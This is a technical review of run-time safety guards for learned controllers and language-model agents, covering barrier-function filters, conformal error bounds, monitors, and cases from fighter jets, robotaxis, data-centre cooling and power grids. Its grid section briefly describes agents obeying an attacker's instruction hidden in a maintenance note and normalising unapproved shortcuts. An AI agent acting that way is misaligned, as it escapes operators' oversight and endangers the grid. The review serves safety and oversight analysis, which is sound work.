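*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single safeguard is enough for a language-model agent. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the caregiver's intent and the rules before the robot observes its surroundings. The second checks those surroundings and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's motion and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

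The argument for exactly three layers starts from three requirements: check authorisation before acting, check the surroundings once sensors have observed them, and check the motion while it happens. These requirements are reasonable and lead almost directly to three checks at different times, but the step from three checks to three layers is weaker. The paper shows that a design with fewer stages either breaks a requirement or "implicitly" contains all three stages in one component. No working design could then be a counterexample, because any single component that met all three requirements would count as three implicit layers.

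The first requirement is also too simple for the paper's own example, in which a caregiver tells the robot not to disturb people during rest periods. If the robot finds someone asleep outside the scheduled hours, whether it may enter depends on what it has just seen.

Auditors have a better case for keeping the layers visible, because to measure a separate failure rate for each layer, they need to see where one ends and the next begins.

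The paper reports no experiments. It illustrates the arithmetic with success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, chosen with others' benchmarks in mind. These rates give a cautious lower bound of 0.77, which is correct. A second bound adds back the probability that two layers fail together, 0.02 for each pair, and gives 0.830. Bensalem and colleagues call this a lower bound, but it's higher than the 0.826 they calculate as the exact value, because adding back all three pairs leaves the cases in which all three layers fail out of the count of failures. Adding back only two pairs gives a valid bound of 0.81.

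Their preferred formula multiplies the first layer's success rate by the second's, given that the first succeeded, and then by the third's, given that both did. This formula is also exact, but with their numbers it gives 0.857. Two exact formulas for the same probability must agree, so the assumed numbers are inconsistent. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a sound way to estimate these rates for language-model agents, whose successive steps depend on each other. They therefore call their bounds a target for certification rather than usable certificates.

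Zheng and colleagues propose a broader agenda, based on discussions at Shonan Seminar 235, that includes verifying the translation between layers as well as the layers themselves. If a perception system leaves a pedestrian out of the map, a planner's proof can be correct for the map but not for the actual road. The group wants every item in the map to include its source, its uncertainty (which could come from statistical bounds on perception) and the conditions under which it is valid. They also want components to output "unknown" rather than a guess.

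The agenda contains no new theorem or experiment. The results it cites mostly concern single components or small closed loops, such as an emergency braking controller, and it lists joining evidence across a whole system as an open challenge. It also assumes that large models help to build maps, plans and specifications but don't control the machine directly. A vision-language-action model that turns images straight into motion has no such map to check.

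Zheng and colleagues warn against merging proofs, test results and measured rates into a single confidence score, which is roughly what multiplying three probabilities does. They hope that when a layer is replaced, only the contracts affected by the change will need checking again, but this depends on the kind of evidence behind each contract. The cart tracker's 0.3 m bound doesn't need rechecking when the planner changes, because it covers every plan up to 1.2 m/s, whichever planner produced it. But if the tracker's only evidence is a 99 per cent success rate on the old planner's plans, engineers have to measure the rate again, because the new planner's plans may include movements that the old one's never did.

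## When the measured state or the model is wrong

The proofs so far concern the plant's true state and true equations of motion, but a running monitor or filter works from a model of the plant and an estimate of its state computed from sensor readings. If either is wrong, the plant can crash even if the code follows its rule exactly.

### What an error of 1 m or 0.2 s costs

The simple filter passes every command until the cart can only just stop, then brakes fully. At 10 m/s, it should start braking 10 m from the wall. If the distance sensor reads 1 m too far, braking starts at 9 m and the cart hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. If the readings are correct but 0.2 s old, a coasting cart is 2 m closer than the reading, so braking starts at 8 m and the cart hits the wall at 4.5 m/s.

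The Simplex monitor that checks every 0.1 s has the same problem. Its switching distance of 12.05 m allows for the time between checks and nothing else. To restore the guarantee, engineers add the largest possible distance error ε and count the latency L as extra time before the backup acts:

ε + v(T + L) + 2.5(T + L)² + (v + 5(T + L))²/(2b)

As before, T is the time between checks and b is the braking in m/s². At 10 m/s with T = 0.1 s, this gives:

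| What can be wrong | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.05 m |
| Distance, by 1 m | 13.05 m |
| Readings 0.2 s old | 16.45 m |
| Both | 17.45 m |
| Both, and a wet floor cuts braking to 4 m/s² | 20.8 m |

Latency adds a lot to the required distance here because the formula assumes full acceleration during the delay. A monitor that records which commands it passed can require less. If the cart was coasting, the monitor can subtract 2 m from the old reading, and 14.05 m is enough. It can't correct the 1 m error this way because the error's direction is unknown. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot's sensors have different rates, noise and delays, so L has to cover the slowest reading that the monitor uses.

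### Filters that allow for a wrong estimate

A barrier-function filter can include the error in its inequality. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, use

∇h(x̂) · (f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂ + L₃‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂)

where x̂ is the estimate and ε is its largest possible error. The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how fast ∇h · f, αh and ∇h · g can change with the state. The last term grows with the command, since a mistake about what a command will do matters more when the command is large. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, later tried the method on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

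If the cart's speed is exact and only its distance is uncertain, the extra term is αε. At a measured 12 m and 10 m/s, with α = 1, an error of up to 1 m raises the required braking from 4 to 4.5 m/s². Below a measured 11 m, the condition requires more braking than the brakes can deliver. The cart can then brake fully and still be safe, because full braking works from every recoverable state, but many plants have no single command that does.

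Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, avoid having to know ε in advance. A wrong estimate leads the filter to a wrong command, so they treat it as an error in the command and add a fixed safety term:

∇h · (f + gu) ≥ −αh + γ₁‖∇h · g‖ + γ₂‖∇h · g‖²

If the command is never off by more than γ₁, the plant stays in the safe set. If the error can reach a larger value D, h can fall as low as −(D − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂). With α = 1, γ₁ = 0.3 and γ₂ = 0.1, a command error of 0.8 m/s² lets the cart's h fall to −0.625, so the cart could reach the wall at up to 2.5 m/s. Safety degrades gradually, which is useful, but the result assumes the brakes are strong enough to meet the inequality, and the engineer still needs a bound on the error to know how far h can fall.

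Steering round an obstacle is harder than stopping before a wall, because an error in position can change which way the robot should turn. A filter that looks for one command that is safe at every possible position may find that half the positions call for left and half for right. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, take the worst case only for the part of the inequality that doesn't depend on the command:

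min over possible states s of [∇h(s) · f(s) + αh(s)] + ∇h(x̂) · g(x̂)u ≥ 0

This leaves one gap, since g may differ between the estimate and the true state. If a quick calculation after each step shows that the gap is harmless, the command is provably safe. A second version replaces the minimisation with a neural network, which is faster but has no guarantee.

The filters were compared on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and an obstacle of radius 0.25 m. The error in the state estimate stayed constant throughout each flight. The table shows the results of 1,000 flights per filter at a noise setting of 0.3.

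| Filter | Unsafe flights | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed safety term, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed safety term, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
| One command safe at every possible state | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for part of the inequality | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned version | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The experimenters also tested the learned version on a four-legged robot whose odometry underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18 per cent, and they added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten runs, compared with seven of ten when it used a standard filter. With ten runs each, that difference could be due to chance. They had set the error bound to cover both errors, so the test doesn't show what happens when the bound is too small.

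### Noise that makes the commands oscillate

The errors in those simulations were constant within a flight. Random noise changes with every reading and causes a different problem. *The Space-Time Transform* (Malik, September 2026) simulated a plant whose command sets the rate of change of acceleration, up to 3.2 m/s³ in either direction. The plant started 9.3 m from a boundary, moving towards it at 6 m/s, and the controller's command before filtering was the full 3.2 m/s³ towards the boundary. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 m in position and 0.3 m/s in speed, and the acceleration reading was exact. Each filter ran 200 times a second in 50 runs of 6.5 seconds each.

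Two standard barrier filters kept the plant safe in 64 per cent of runs. Adding a 5 cm buffer raised this to 100 per cent, but the command still swung back and forth by about 1.7 m/s³ per step on average. The filter's inequality multiplies the measured speed by 6.71, so speed noise of 0.3 m/s shifts the required command by about 2 m/s³ from one reading to the next. Malik warns that such commands could overheat motors and wear out gearboxes on a real machine.

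A 5 cm buffer was enough for 10 cm of noise because the plant responds slowly and averages the noise out. With the standard filters, the plant's closest approach to the boundary was on average 1 cm inside it, so the violations probably went only centimetres past it. A constant error of 10 cm would not average out, and would have pushed the buffered plant about 4 cm past the boundary.

Malik's filter smooths part of the inequality over time. It was also safe in every run, and its command changed less than 1 per cent as much in total. But smoothing adds delay, and a version with a different smoothing rule was safe in only 92 per cent of runs. The proof allows for the delay by guaranteeing that the state stays within a set slightly larger than the original safe set.

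Smoothing the distance to the boundary before it reached the filter gave 0 per cent. In that design the command drops out of the inequality, so the filter can't act. An ordinary state estimator doesn't have this defect, because it passes smoothed positions and speeds to an unchanged inequality. The result is therefore not a reason to avoid using one.

### Learning the size of the error from data

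Most of these formulas need a number for the largest error. For the plant's model, engineers can drive the machine, compare its measured motion with the model's prediction, and bound the difference by some q. The filter then requires

∇h · (f + gu) − q‖∇h‖ ≥ −αh

If the cart's acceleration towards the wall is never more than 0.5 m/s² above the model's prediction, full braking delivers at least 4.5 m/s², and the barrier function has to change to h = d − v²/9. At 12 m and 10 m/s with α = 1, the filter now requires 4.6 m/s² of commanded braking instead of 4. Subtracting q while keeping the old h would fail near the boundary, because the filter would require more than full braking there. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses a bound that varies with the state, so the filter is conservative only where the model is poor.

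The largest error in the data is not necessarily the largest that will ever occur. Conformal prediction replaces "never" with a chosen miss rate p, and it works equally well for a network that estimates distance from camera images. Engineers collect n cases in which they know the true state, sort the errors by size, and take the kth smallest as the bound, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − p), rounded up

With 999 errors and a miss rate of 1 per cent, k is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 0.8 m, the next error will be at most 0.8 m with a probability of at least 99 per cent. This holds if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, because its error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it exceeds the bound only if it takes one of the top ten. With fewer than 99 cases, k is larger than n and the rule gives no bound.

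The 99 per cent is an average over all situations. If 1 per cent of the cart's readings come from fog, the bound could be wrong for all of them. The figure also applies to a single reading, so with a camera that takes ten readings a second, the error would exceed the bound about once every ten seconds. To cover a whole run, engineers can instead rank the largest error from each of 999 runs. Splitting the 1 per cent miss rate equally between readings also works but needs far more data. In a run of 50 readings, each gets 0.02 per cent, which takes at least 4,999 calibration runs.

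*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses such bounds because there is no equation for camera images. Its reachability analysis leaves out the images and assumes that the network's estimate can be off by any amount up to the bound. Because errors depend on where the plant is, the paper calculates separate bounds for different regions. For a simulated car that finds its position from images, using seven regions made the enclosures 21 per cent narrower than those from the best bounds that varied only with time, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48.

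They also showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car stays about 21 cm from the walls for five seconds. That took over 200 hours and improved on the time-based bounds by only 1 cm. In *Perceive With Confidence*, a 2024 study of robot navigation, a bound calibrated in simulation held for a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs, though the guaranteed safety rate was only 85 per cent.

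### When the controller changes its own data

The rank rule requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and changing the controller can break this resemblance. Suppose engineers calibrate the cart's camera at 5 m/s and get a small error bound. The filter then needs less margin, so the network drives at 10 m/s, the images blur, and the errors exceed the bound. Recalibrating at 10 m/s changes the margin again, which also changes how the network drives.

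For adaptive cruise control, *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) requires the filter to be frozen during calibration over whole runs, because putting the new bound into the filter changes the runs. The changed filter then needs fresh calibration or another bound. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges a similar gap, since its system may switch to the safe controller at different moments in use than during calibration.

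Other people also react to the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The planner keeps clear of a circle around the pedestrian's predicted position, and the circle should contain the pedestrian throughout 90 per cent of runs. The share of runs in which it did fell almost to zero in the early rounds when the method recalibrated after each change of plan but ignored the pedestrian's reaction to the new plan. The share also collapsed with a fixed radius of about 0.54 m, when roughly 0.78 m was needed. A pedestrian who leaves the circle isn't necessarily hit, but the safety guarantee depends on the pedestrian staying inside it.

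Their remedy is to enlarge the radius before the plan changes:

new radius = q + β × (largest change in the car's commands)

Here q is the radius measured under the old plan, and β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit change in the commands. In a second test, with drones, the radius started at 8 m. The data supported a radius of 1.31 m, but the method reduced it only to 3.82 m in the first round, then gathered new data and eventually settled near 1 m. Every method avoided all collisions, so the test doesn't show that the caution was necessary. Choosing β is a harder problem, because nobody has a proven limit on how strongly pedestrians react to cars.

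Another approach reweights the old data to resemble the new conditions, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the necessary quantities are hard to evaluate when there are many variables. Yet another adjusts the bound as errors occur. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines this approach with a learned filter. The guarantee for this approach typically concerns the average miss rate over a long period, so it offers little protection if the first miss causes a crash.

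### Checking the assumptions while the plant runs

A monitor can also test whether an assumption still holds, for example by comparing the cart's measured loss of speed under braking with the expected loss. In 0.1 s of full braking the cart should lose 0.5 m/s, or 0.4 m/s on the wet floor. If the speed reading is noisy by 0.3 m/s, a single comparison can't distinguish the two. After a full second the difference is 1 m/s, which is much easier to detect, but a cart that began braking at 10 m/s on the wet floor has by then travelled 8 m. The monitor therefore has to test the brakes well before the cart needs them, or the switching distance has to allow for the wet floor from the start.

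Engineers test a monitor on recorded or simulated drives where they know whether a fault is present. The miss rate is the share of faults that raise no alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free checks that raise one. A more sensitive threshold usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate. *Safe Perception* (2022), which describes a monitor for automated vehicles, sets targets of under 0.2 per cent misses and under 2 per cent false alarms. If a 2 per cent false-alarm rate applied to every check, ten checks a second could produce 720 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would cut this to about one every three and a half hours if the false alarms were independent, but it would add 0.2 s of delay and cause a few more misses.

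False alarms can cause needless braking, so *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores a monitor on both the safety it adds and how much it reduces the system's availability. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) tested fault detection on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and found that detecting faults could prevent accidents in simulation with negligible extra computation.

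Zheng and colleagues want components to report a degraded state as well as "unknown", and to state the sensor quality and latency they assume. On a "degraded" report, the cart could slow down, or increase ε from 1 m to 3 m so that it switches 2 m earlier. On "unknown", it should use a backup that doesn't need the doubtful sensor. Full braking needs no distance reading, so the cart can use it if the last good reading left enough room to stop. The time taken to detect a fault counts as latency. If the monitor takes 0.5 s to detect a frozen sensor, the switching distance at 10 m/s rises from 12.05 m to 23.8 m.

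*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a planner that always has a fallback plan leading to states where the robot can remain safe without fully knowing its position. The runtime monitor sometimes triggers the fallback unnecessarily, and the design has no way to return to normal operation afterwards.

### When one fault misleads both the controller and its guard

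A margin covers errors only up to a certain size. If the camera misses the wall entirely, the error has no limit, and a filter that uses the same camera misses the wall too. The rover's monitor would fail this way with a glass door. The standard filter on the four-legged robot had a milder form of this failure because it used the same drifting position estimate that the robot steered by.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) concludes that checking for missed or non-existent objects requires a redundant sensor. The two sensors' failures may still be related. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss the wall once in 1,000 approaches. If the misses are independent, both fail together once in a million approaches. If 5 per cent of the camera's misses have a cause that also disables the radar, such as a power fault, both fail about once in 20,000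 approaches, or 50 times as often. Improving either sensor alone barely lowers this rate if the shared cause remains.

When the sensors disagree, the guard can use the shorter distance. This protects the cart when one sensor misses a wall, but it also means that a false detection by either sensor stops the cart. The guard and the controller can also share a wrong model. If engineers train the controller in a simulator where the cart brakes at 5 m/s² and design the guard for the same braking, both will be wrong on a wet floor, where the cart brakes more slowly, however many sensors it has.

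Tests can hide faults that the controller and the guard share. In the cruise-control experiments, the filter read the simulator's exact state, which it won't have on the road, and the study did not cover errors in estimating that state. A more informative test gives the controller and the guard the same false reading, for instance by removing the wall from the camera image, and records whether anything stops the cart.

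## Aircraft, vehicles, power grids and industrial plants

Before a learned controller can fly a jet or run a plant, someone must approve it, and the people who work with its guard must leave the guard switched on. Fighter aircraft have a long record on both points, starting with a guard for human pilots.

### Auto GCAS

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn of nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled it upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

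The system has no learned components. It uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict the path the jet would follow if it started to recover now. When that path touches a safety buffer around the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. In Simplex terms, this single manoeuvre is the backup.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

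The engineers therefore had to define a false recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started to recover when they felt they had to. From the results, the engineers decided that a recovery isn't false if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A jet descending at 200 m/s covers 300 m in that time.

They also blocked automatic recoveries during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and whenever a supporting subsystem had failed. These blocks prevent dangerous or unwanted manoeuvres but leave the jet unprotected in those conditions. A conscious pilot can always interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and can choose smaller buffers for low flying.

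In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If the recoveries were independent trials, the failure rate would be below about 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The system entered service in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the system is on all active F-22s, nearly all of the US Air Force's F-35As and about two thirds of F-16s.

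The software was fully functional by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme after a study of accidents. In 2003 a reviewer found that the study had counted accidents without dividing them by flying hours. The corrected figures showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

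### Learned agents in fighter jets

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight controls. Between December 2022 and September 2023, learned agents flew it on 21 test flights, which included mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The jet's safety system dates from the late 1990s and, according to The Air Current, monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands control to a human safety pilot.

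Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots". He nevertheless rated every test flight as low risk (no riskier than normal flying in an F-16) because the safety trips protect the aircraft whatever the agent does. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this protection lets the team update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness problems. Over the 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

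The safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it leaves out automatic trips, which need no action from the pilot. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reported that officials also declined to say how often the agents won. The flights are therefore better evidence for the guard than for the agents.

In April 2026 the agents began to act on live data from an infrared sensor. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that they used it to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. If the sensor reported a target that wasn't there, an agent would presumably chase it. The safety trips would still keep the jet within its flight limits, but they wouldn't detect the false target. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler,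 2026) describes a parallel programme in which engineers installed an agent from an outside supplier and tested rules that keep agents within limits set by the user.

There is only one X-62A, but in July 2026 DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with an add-on kit. The kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The pilot on board monitors the agent and can switch between human and AI control.

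A drone has nobody on board to take over. Thomas (2024) describes how a test team prepared reinforcement-learning agents to fly the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet. The agents commanded the load factor (the g-force that the jet pulls), the roll rate and the throttle. The team used several protections:

- A limiter clipped each command to a fixed range.
- A trip disabled the agent if the jet exceeded its speed or altitude limits.
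- The agent had a second set of trips and disabled itself if it crossed a limit.
- During training in simulation, the agents learned to stay within the limits.

A fixed command limit isn't enough on its own, because it doesn't depend on the plant's state. The cart's limit of ±5 m/s² never stopped it from hitting the wall. The altitude trip does depend on the state, but its threshold needs enough margin for the jet to recover after the agent is disabled. Separate programmes had developed the drone and the agents, so the team also carried out a hazard analysis of the combined system before flying it.

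### A gentler guard on the same jet

A safety trip ends the experiment, whereas a filter can let the jet keep flying along a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe what they believe is the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Their backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. A computer repeatedly simulates this turn from the jet's present state x and calculates

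h(x) = the smaller of the lowest safety margin during the turn and a measure of whether the turn is complete at the end

If h is at least zero, the jet can still turn back safely. The command is then a blend,

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup

where λ is 0 far from any limit and rises towards 1 as h approaches zero. An ordinary barrier-function filter needs the gradient of h, which here would mean calculating how the whole simulated turn changes with each state variable. Blending only needs the value of h, so it is practical for an aircraft model with many variables.

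How tightly the jet can turn determines how early the guard has to act. In a level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the load in g is 1/cos φ and the radius is V²/(g tan φ). At 200 m/s, a 60° bank puts a load of 2 g on the jet and gives a radius of about 2.4 km. A 75° bank raises the load to 3.9 g and cuts the radius to 1.1 km. A jet flying straight at a boundary has to start turning at least one radius away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the bank. In one test the guard banked the jet to 75°, which used almost all of the 4 g it was allowed.

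The team flew 14 test points on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. The guard held the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet without taking full control from the pilot. It also kept the jet out of restricted airspace while the pilot repeatedly tried to roll towards it.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The guard limited the commanded load, and the real jet's response overshot the command. They limited the command because that was much simpler than limiting the load itself. An operator with a hard structural limit would have to set the command limit lower.

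Fourteen successes alone would be compatible with a failure rate of 19 per cent. The formal guarantee is stronger evidence, but it applies to a simplified model of the aircraft. No learned agent took part in these tests. A pilot trying to break the rules may test the system more harshly than most agents would, but an agent can reverse its commands many times a second, faster than any person can.

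### Rules for civil aircraft

Commercial aircraft must meet a much stricter safety standard than aircraft on a test range. Hobbs and colleagues define an "extremely improbable" failure as one that occurs at most once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through flight testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, so approval has to depend on how engineers designed and checked the system. DO-178C, the usual software standard, calls for engineers to trace code back to requirements, which nobody can do for the individual weights of a neural network.

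One way around this is to constrain the network from outside. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to use run-time assurance to limit an aircraft function that is too complex to verify by ordinary means. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have a joint project, ARP6983/ED-324, that instead sets out a process for developing and approving the machine-learned component itself. The two approaches can complement each other, since a run-time safeguard may need a learned component to detect the hazard.

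Europe was still developing its rules for learned components in late 2026. The aviation regulator EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, they cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and systems based on supervised or unsupervised learning. They don't cover reinforcement learning, the method used to train the XQ-58A's agents.

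In a newer discussion document, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation. A company that wanted to certify a reinforcement-learning autopilot for airliners would therefore have had draft guidance but no finished EASA specification to meet. The military flights went ahead under separate authorities.

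### Road vehicles

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced that the new Mercedes-Benz CLA would run two driving stacks in parallel. An end-to-end network turns sensor data into a driving path and does most of the driving, while a classical stack acts as a guardrail. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that an evaluator checks whether the network can handle the situation, and that the car falls back on the classical stack if it can't. The system is a driver-assistance feature, so a human driver must supervise it and can override it.

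This resembles Simplex, but the switching rule is much harder to justify. The cart's monitor compares a distance with a formula, whereas a car's evaluator has to account for what other road users might do and can only protect people the car's perception system has detected.

A driverless taxi can't hand control to a driver, so its safety record matters more. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), published in Fortune, reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That distance is long enough to compare injuries but barely long enough to compare deaths, because US road crashes kill only a little over one person per 100 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about three fatal crashes over the same distance.

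On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these incidents wouldn't appear in its crash statistics. A guard that only prevents collisions might not have reacted, because an empty closed lane looks clear.

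ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives carmakers guidance on safety and AI. It supplements two older standards, ISO 26262 for faults in a car's electronics and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. The freeway incidents seem closer to the second kind. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard, and companies that follow it still need permission to operate. In California, state agencies grant that permission and can restrict it, as they did with Waymo.

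### Data centres and chemical plants

Industrial plants often change slowly, which makes them easier for a learned controller to run than a car or a jet. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), by DeepMind, describes a system that chose cooling settings for Google's data centres every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how much energy each possible action would use. The system discarded actions that broke the safety constraints and picked the most efficient of the rest.

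The plant's own control system then checked the chosen settings against the operators' limits. The operators could switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time. They kept the limits narrow for safety, which reduced the energy savings somewhat. The savings still rose from about 12 per cent to about 30 per cent after several months.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports a later trial in which a learned controller saved about 9 and 13 per cent of energy at two commercial sites. The savings from one company's well-instrumented data centres therefore may not carry over to other buildings.

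Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, gave a reinforcement-learning system more direct control. In early 2022, the system controlled valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had previously adjusted these valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't handle the interaction between the column's heat supply and liquid levels. The engineers trained the system on a simulator and checked its behaviour against past plant data before connecting it. The plant's owner adopted it permanently in 2023. Yokogawa reported a 40 per cent reduction in steam use compared with manual control, but this doesn't show how much of the reduction required learning.

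Process plants normally also have a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts the process down when a measurement passes a limit. It plays the same role as the X-62A's safety trips. Because the system is separate, a bad command from the learned controller can't disable it but may still cause an expensive shutdown.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, classifies AI partly by this separation. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function, AI that could affect one indirectly, and AI separated well enough to have no effect on one. A learned controller behind an independent shutdown system is meant to fall in the last category. To place it there, engineers have to show that no single fault, such as the failure of a shared sensor or power supply, can affect both the controller and the shutdown system. ISO and IEC have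 started work on a technical specification, TS 22440, that would turn the report's ideas into requirements.

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This non-binding guidance advises operators of operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment) to keep people responsible for decisions, build in ways to fail safely, and not let language models make safety decisions. It also treats the learned component as something an attacker could take over, a risk that measured failure rates don't cover.

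### Power grids

As of August 2026, Zhang and colleagues knew of only a few language-model agents for grid operation, and all of them ran on simulators. These agents therefore have no field record to compare with those of the aircraft or the cooling systems.

Zhang and colleagues expect demand for such agents to grow because wind and solar power force operators to reschedule generation more often, and the number of licensed dispatchers can't grow as fast. An agent that only gives advice may not help much, because if operators reschedule every 15 minutes, a dispatcher has to read, understand and approve each proposal within that time.

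Approval is difficult because grid rules authorise actions. A dispatcher may issue a particular order, and a relay may trip at a particular setting. An agent instead receives a goal and decides for itself which data to read, which tools to run and whom to ask for help. Zhang and colleagues predict several failures that a check on individual actions would miss:

- **Double promises.** An agent buys 5 MW of reserve from a battery that has already promised the same 5 MW to another operator. The books show 10 MW, but the grid has only 5.
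- **Orders hidden in text.** An agent reads a maintenance note that contains an instruction from an attacker and follows it.
- **Crossed security zones.** Grid companies isolate control computers from office networks. An agent becomes more useful as it combines data from both, and each new connection weakens the isolation.
- **Unapproved habits.** An agent remembers a shortcut that worked and keeps using it until it becomes normal practice, though nobody ever approved it.

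The proposed remedy for double promises is a ledger that ties each commitment to a unique physical resource. It resembles a conventional guard, because a small program can check whether anyone has already promised a given battery. There is no such simple test for unapproved habits, so the proposal is to record what the agent read, remembered and decided in enough detail for people to reconstruct it.

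Zhang and colleagues would also approve an agent again whenever its memory or tools change. The X-62A team, by contrast, flies new agents within hours. It can do so because the jet has more than 200 limits that protect it whichever agent is flying, while the grid has no comparable limits covering everything an agent might do to pursue a goal.

### Who earns the safety credit?

The same approval argument appears in several of these cases. Engineers verify a small guard thoroughly and base the safety argument on it alone, so they can replace the learned controller freely. For this reason, Hobbs and colleagues call run-time assurance a near-term path to certification.

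The argument has a simple arithmetic form:

accident rate = (how often the controller needs rescuing) × (chance that the guard fails) + (rate of accidents that the guard doesn't cover)

Suppose a learned controller needs the guard to intervene once in 100 hours, and the guard fails once in 10,000 interventions. Accidents of the kind that the guard covers then happen once in a million hours. Reducing that to once in a billion hours would require either a guard that fails only once in ten million interventions or a controller that needs intervention a thousand times less often. The second option counts the controller's own reliability toward the safety target, so somebody would have to demonstrate that reliability. A regulator who gives the controller no such credit has to assume that it might need intervention at any moment.

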